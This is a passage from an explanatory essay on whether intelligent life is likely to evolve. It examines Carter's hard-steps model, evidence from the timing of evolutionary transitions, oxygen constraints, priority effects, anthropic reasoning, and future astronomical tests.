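| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 2% | 0.03% |
| 6.4 | 2.4 | 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 82% | 37% | 13% |

Carter originally used a window of ten billion years, the approximate lifetime of the Sun, and allowed for one or two hard steps. But the Sun is slowly getting brighter. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) cites models in which the biosphere, or at least land plants, will die out 1.0 to 1.9 billion years from now. These forecasts give the two shorter windows, which raise the implied number of hard steps in our past from about one to between two and five.

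The estimate is also very loose. With a window of 5.5 billion years, one hard step fits well with the date humans appeared, and ten can't be ruled out. And the formula can't show that there were any hard steps, because that is one of its assumptions.

### Five locks and an hour

The model also predicts the timing of the steps before the last one. Hard steps should come at roughly equal intervals on average, however much they differ in difficulty. The economist Robin Hanson compares the steps to locks that someone has to pick by trial and error within an hour, where we hear only about the people who succeed. For those people, a lock that normally takes a minute still takes about a minute. But a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a hundred will take them about the same time on average, because they must have been lucky enough to pick both well within the hour.

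Mills and colleagues tested this on the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells (eukaryotes), animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. They doubt that hard steps exist, but accept that this spacing makes the model more plausible.

Even spacing may not support the model much. If the model is right, the gaps should be equal only on average and should vary a great deal in any one history. Four gaps would all be within a factor of three of one another only about 10% of the time. Earth's candidates are therefore, if anything, more evenly spaced than expected, though their dates are uncertain and people may have chosen them partly because they are well spaced.

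If five hard steps led to us and the last has only just happened, the chance that any of the other four fell in the past 6 million years is about 0.5%. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If the model is right, there may have been one such step in that time, perhaps language, but almost certainly not several.

### What the other dates add

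Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, used the dates of several transitions to estimate how long each would typically take. They began with a prior, a spread of probabilities chosen before looking at the dates. It gives equal weight to every factor of ten in waiting time, from the division time of a fast-growing bacterium to $10^{10}$ billion years. They then calculated how well each combination of waiting times fits the dates, and corrected for the fact that we could only observe a history in which every step finished in time.

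The results below show their final probability that evolution has a better than 1% chance of completing all the steps while Earth is habitable.

| Steps in the model | Before using the dates | After using the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% |
| Life, complex cells, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% |

These figures depend heavily on the prior, so they are less decisive than they look. A step that took a billion years on Earth probably has a typical wait of at least 100 million years, so the dates are strong evidence against short waits. But they can't distinguish a typical wait of 100 billion years from one of a billion billion, because wherever the step happened early enough for observers to evolve, they would see much the same history in either case. The probability of very long waits therefore depends on how long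 a wait the prior allows.

A rough calculation shows how much the prior's upper limit matters. Suppose the dates rule out waits below 0.1 billion years. The range from there to $10^{10}$ billion years spans eleven factors of ten, and more than nine of them cover waits longer than Earth's habitable window. If the prior had stopped at 1,000 billion years, the range would span four factors of ten, and only a little over two would cover waits that long.

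Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that their upper limit is arbitrary. In the three-step model, though, they would have to lower it to about 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that evolution had a better than 10% chance of succeeding. They think nobody knows enough to justify such a low limit. If a step needs a specific combination of $N$ features that are useless separately, the chance of hitting on it falls as $2^{-N}$, which is about one in a trillion for 40 features. But selection can build up features one at a time if each is useful. Eyes evolved this way, and biologists disagree about whether language did too.

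The early origin of life also doesn't settle whether human-level intelligence was an accident. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) points out that if the later steps are slow, only planets where life started early will have had time to produce intelligent observers.

### Perhaps the conditions came late

Carter wrote that it was hard to think of any reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. Mills and colleagues reply that there are several possible geological reasons, mainly oxygen.

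For roughly the first half of Earth's history, the air contained almost no oxygen. Complex cells probably needed some, so they probably couldn't have evolved before about 2.2 billion years ago. Judging by the highest places where people live permanently, humans need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level. An open fire needs about 88%. The atmosphere has reliably had that much only for the past 400 million years or so, which is about 9% of Earth's history.

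This changes Carter's calculation considerably. If the window for animals like us opened 400 million years ago and will close in 1.0 to 1.9 billion years, humans appeared only 17% to 29% of the way through it, so there is no late arrival to explain. It also looks unlikely that there were several hard steps after the window opened. Five such steps would be completed this early in at most 0.2% of the cases where all five are completed before the window closes.

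But one hard step since then would still fit the timing well. On planets where a single hard step happens in time, it is equally likely to happen at any point in the window, so it would happen in the first 17% to 29% of the window about 17% to 29% of the time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of this, in which land vertebrates had to wait for oxygen and intelligence had to wait for land vertebrates. Faster rates became more probable, but rates that give intelligence less than a one in a trillion chance still had over 60% of the probability. So removing Carter's coincidence removes a reason to think that intelligence is improbable, but doesn't provide much reason to think that it's likely.

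The explanation also depends on oxygen arriving reliably. Mills and colleagues suggest that once microbes evolved oxygen-producing photosynthesis, it was mostly a matter of time before the air became oxygenated. If oxygenation instead depended on lucky geology, a replay of evolution could fail at that step.

### Why something might evolve only once without being unlikely

Carter's followers usually look for hard steps among things that evolved only once. In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij questioned whether evolving only once is good evidence that a step was hard. He compared 23 innovations that biologists considered unique, such as the genetic code and feathers, with 55 that had evolved repeatedly. According to Live Science, most of the unique ones were more than half a billion years old, while many of the repeated ones came much later.

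Evolution may have been less repetitive in the distant past, or the evidence of repetition may have disappeared. As *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* explains, Vermeij favoured the second explanation. He found that, among groups with a fossil record that had fairly recently evolved a repeated innovation, 50% to 75% had five or fewer species. Groups this small can easily die out and leave no recognisable trace a billion years later.

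Mills and colleagues illustrate this with an amoeba called *Paulinella*. Plants and algae photosynthesise with chloroplasts, which descend from bacteria that an ancestral cell took in more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a unique event. But *Paulinella*'s ancestors took in a different photosynthetic bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago, and it has become something very like a chloroplast. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If those three species had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly still think cells had acquired photosynthesis in this way only once.

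Human language is the only recent one among Vermeij's unique innovations. This makes his explanation harder to apply to human-level intelligence, because evidence of other languages has had much less time to disappear. UC Davis reports that Vermeij thought language was such a good idea that it would reappear if evolution were replayed, but his data support that claim less well for language than for the other innovations.

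Another possibility is a priority effect, in which the first lineage to acquire a trait prevents others from acquiring it. Darwin suggested in a letter that life no longer originates because existing organisms would eat any promising new matter. Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026) modelled a case in detail in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*. Organisms have evolved the ability to live on light only twice, once using chlorophyll and once using a much simpler system based on retinal, a pigment also found in our eyes. In the model, chlorophyll systems do better in dim light because they get more energy from each unit of light, while retinal systems do better in bright light because they get more energy from each unit of protein. The crossover is close to where retinal systems become unusually common in the real ocean.

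A third system for living on light would start out crude and have to compete with two that evolution has been improving for billions of years. Burnetti and colleagues conclude that such systems may be much easier to evolve than the two origins suggest. Their model shows why a new system would fail, but it can't show how often new systems appear.

The first lineage may also destroy the conditions that allowed it to arise. Dirk Schulze-Makuch and William Bains call this "pulling up the ladder". Life seems to have begun without oxygen and later filled the air with it, so it could hardly begin the same way today.

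Mills and colleagues argue that all five candidate hard steps could have happened only once for reasons other than improbability, and that researchers should check whether they did. They don't claim that they have refuted the hard-steps model or that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable. Some of the reasons are more convincing than others. For example, Mills and colleagues report that two biologists dismissed as "ecologically naive" the idea that the ancestors of today's complex cells drove all their rivals to extinction.

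### The case that language really was hard

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, think most lists of hard steps leave out the two that matter, the genetic code and symbolic language. (Carter first suggested the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the brain.) Both the genetic code and language are useless without something to interpret them, and the interpreter depends on the code. Cells read their genes using molecular machinery, but the instructions for building that machinery are in the genes. Similarly, a new word is useless until someone else understands it, and people learn what most words mean partly through other words.

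Prokopenko and colleagues conjecture that such systems can get started only along a narrow path, and that most populations drift off it and end up with something simpler. This would explain why many animals have alarm calls and none has a grammar. The conjecture gives a reason to think language is hard to evolve, but no estimate of how hard. A few dozen words might be useful long before any grammar exists, in which case selection could make the path much wider.

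### Would a first technological species prevent a second?

Even if human-level intelligence were easy to evolve, we shouldn't expect to find another species that has it now. Suppose that suitable animals on Earth reach it once every ten million years on average. The chance of a second species reaching it within 300,000 years of the first, which is how long *Homo sapiens* has existed, would be only about 3%. So our being alone now shows very little about how hard it is to evolve, even without any priority effect.

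The single appearance of human-level intelligence is even weaker evidence that it is hard to evolve if the first species to develop it stops others from doing so. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our relatives, and that *Homo sapiens* then took over the niche and drove the others extinct. Researchers dispute whether our ancestors caused the Neanderthals' extinction. Shulman and Bostrom argue more generally that if a technological species usually prevents others from evolving, most civilisations will find themselves alone, however easily intelligence evolves.

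Humans probably could prevent another lineage from evolving human-level intelligence. Crows or octopuses would need a very long time to evolve the ability to do physics, and humans can destroy a habitat in a decade. But this effect would last only as long as humans do. Oxygen stayed in the air long after the first microbes that made it had died, whereas most of the places we occupy would become available again if we disappeared. Other kinds of dominance don't seem to prevent human-level intelligence, since social insects didn't stop apes from evolving it.

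The long period before humans is more informative than the short period since. If technological species evolved on average once every ten million years, the chance of none in 60 million years would be about 0.25%. This suggests a lower rate, unless an earlier technological species would have prevented us from evolving. In that case, we could only find ourselves on a planet where there hadn't been one, whatever the rate. Carter's argument is better. If technological species evolved that easily, the first one on most planets would appear soon after suitable animals did. Whether humans did depends on which animals count as suitable. Land animals have had enough oxygen for 400 million years, but the large brains of apes, dolphins and crows mostly evolved in the last 35 million.

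Priority effects can also make human-level intelligence less likely. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that several designs of nervous system were possible, and that only a few could have led to human-level intelligence. If the first design to evolve filled all the niches, and was usually one that couldn't lead to human-level intelligence, most planets would never reach it. The dates on the successful planets would still look normal, so Carter's method couldn't detect the problem.

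### Could there have been an earlier civilisation?

All of this assumes that we would know if another species had got there before us. Schmidt and Frank (2018), in *The Silurian Hypothesis*, asked whether geologists could detect an industrial civilisation from millions of years ago. (They named the hypothesis after intelligent reptiles in the television series *Doctor Who*, and don't suggest that any such civilisation existed.)

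An earlier civilisation's buildings and machines wouldn't last. Cities cover less than 1% of the Earth's surface, and the oldest large piece of exposed surface, in the Negev Desert, is about 1.8 million years old. Nearly all the ocean floor from before about 170 million years ago has sunk back into the Earth. Fossils are rare too. Only a few thousand nearly complete dinosaur skeletons exist, or a handful for each 100,000 years, so a species as short-lived as ours has been so far could easily be missing from the fossil record. Schmidt and Frank conclude that direct evidence of a civilisation more than about 4 million years old would probably never be found.

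Chemical traces would spread much further. Burning fossil fuels changes the proportions of carbon isotopes (atoms of different weights) in the oceans, warming changes those of oxygen, and both changes end up in sediment. But sea-floor sediment builds up by a few centimetres every thousand years at best, so three centuries of industry would leave a layer about a centimetre thick. Several natural episodes of rapid warming have left similar traces. A civilisation that lasted longer might not leave more, because it would have had to become less wasteful to survive.

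Some traces would be harder to explain by natural processes, such as plastics, synthetic molecules and unusual concentrations of metals. Nobody knows how many of these would last for tens of millions of years. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) adds the remains of large mines to the list. Nuclear waste might remain detectable for longer than any of these. Analysts found traces of Oklo's natural reactors after two billion years, though only because a company happened to be mining there.

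An earlier industrial civilisation is therefore possible, but the fossil record provides evidence against it beyond the lack of obvious ruins. Schmidt and Frank note that one could look for species that might have led to a civilisation. Large-brained toolmakers lived on several continents for well over a million years before *Homo sapiens* appeared. The species behind an earlier civilisation would presumably have had similar relatives, which would have had much longer to leave fossils than the civilisation itself. Palaeontologists have found no likely candidates before the recent past. This argument is much stronger for large animals than for octopuses, which rarely fossilise, and a society that never developed industry might leave nothing at all.

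### Abilities our ancestors didn't need

Evidence from abilities that evolved outside our own ancestry is much less affected by the selection effect. Humans had to have ancestors with complex brains, but we could have existed on an Earth where crows were unintelligent and octopuses never evolved. Shulman and Bostrom therefore put most weight on this evidence.

They use echolocation as an example. If we start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them, finding bats on Earth makes the second hypothesis a hundred times as probable as the first, because we could exist without bats. The same reasoning applies to the learning, memory and tool use of crows, elephants and octopuses. These abilities are good evidence that evolution can get from a simple worm-like ancestor to a fairly clever animal without extraordinary luck.

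The remaining steps to human-level intelligence may still be hard. In a set of lecture slides, Shulman gives three explanations that fit the animal evidence. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from such an ancestor. There may be a hard step between a crow's abilities and ours. Or the ancestor may have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to improve, and all its descendants inherited that advantage. The third possibility is a version of Gould's worry about shared inheritance. Comparing animals on Earth can't exclude it, because every animal with a complex brain descends from that ancestor.

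### Does existing count as evidence?

So far, we have not treated our own existence as evidence about how likely intelligence was to evolve, because every civilisation observes that it exists. Some philosophers think it is strong evidence.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether ten people or a thousand will exist, and you find that you are one of them. On the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group that actually exists. Since people would exist either way, you have learned nothing about how the coin landed. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that you should favour possibilities in proportion to the number of observers in them, so you should think a thousand people a hundred times more likely than ten.

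For the million planets with animals, the first rule gives no reason to favour 500,000 civilisations over ten. The second rule makes 500,000 civilisations 50,000 times as probable as ten, even without any fossil evidence. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied the second rule, their result reversed, and nearly all the probability moved to rates at which intelligence reliably evolves.

Even the second rule doesn't favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. We live on a planet 4.5 billion years old and see no sign of intelligent life elsewhere, and few observers would be in that position if intelligence evolved quickly everywhere. Shulman and Bostrom note that this might mean intelligence is moderately hard to evolve, usually taking billions of years but appearing on a fair share of planets with life.

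The main objection to the second rule is that anyone who gives the slightest chance to an infinite universe full of people like us would have to become certain of it, without any astronomical evidence. The first rule also has a problem, because its answers can depend on who belongs in the group, and nobody has a good way to decide that.

*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes another objection to Carter's reasoning, from Daniel Whitmire. Carter treats life on Earth as certain whether life is easy or hard to start, because we already know it's here. Whitmire thinks we should ask how likely life on Earth was before it began, as scientists do when they test a theory against old observations. By that measure, life on Earth was more likely if life is easy to start, so its existence is evidence that life starts easily.

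That would be right if someone had picked Earth without knowing whether it would have life, but we picked it because we live here. If the evidence is only that some planet has life, that was nearly certain to happen given enough planets, even if life is very hard to start. Whitmire's objection is therefore close to the dispute between the two rules, which philosophers haven't resolved.

### What would change the estimate?

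A second independent origin of human-level intelligence on Earth would matter most, because our existence didn't require it. If the typical wait is $\beta$ and there were $\tau$ years in which it could have happened, the chance of at least one more origin is

$$1-e^{-\tau/\beta}$$

The chance of a second origin in the 400 million years available is 33% if the typical wait is a billion years, and 0.04% if it is a trillion. Finding a second origin would therefore favour the shorter wait by about 800 to 1. Evidence that Neanderthals had human-level intelligence would count for much less, since they shared all but the last half a million years or so of our evolution.

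Astronomers may be able to test earlier steps sooner. If Mills and colleagues are right, astronomers should find oxygen in the air of many Earth-like planets, mostly the older ones. If life is common but oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, they should find the gases that simpler microbes produce on many planets, but oxygen on very few.

Small red stars provide another test of the hard-steps model. They can last for about a trillion years, some 200 times as long as Earth's habitable window. The chance of completing $n$ hard steps in time $t$ rises as $t^n$, so two steps would be 40,000 times as likely there, and four would be more than a billion times as likely. Red stars are also far more common than stars like the Sun. If their planets suit complex life, it is very odd that we don't live on one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that something makes these planets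 at least 10,000 times less suitable than Earth. If the planets are well suited to complex life, that would cast serious doubt on the model.

A technosignature, a detectable sign of technology on another planet, would be even stronger evidence. It would come from a completely separate history, unless life on the two planets had a common origin, and we would exist whether or not that technology did. A signal from a nearby star would make it very hard to believe that human-level intelligence is a one-in-a-trillion event.

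Finding no alien technology is harder to interpret. If a fraction $f$ of suitable planets have technology that a search could detect, the chance of finding nothing on $N$ of them is $(1-f)^N$. A thorough search of 1,000 planets that found nothing would count strongly against $f$ being above 0.3%. But $f$ depends on how long civilisations remain detectable as well as on how often they arise. If each civilisation is detectable for 10,000 years, and its planet is habitable for a billion years, then $f$ is at most one in 100,000, even if every suitable planet eventually produces a civilisation. A search of 1,000 planets would then have a 99% chance of finding nothing.

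Finding no life on thousands of Earth-like planets would be evidence that life is hard to start. It would not show whether human-level intelligence was likely to evolve on a planet that already had fish, insects and primates.
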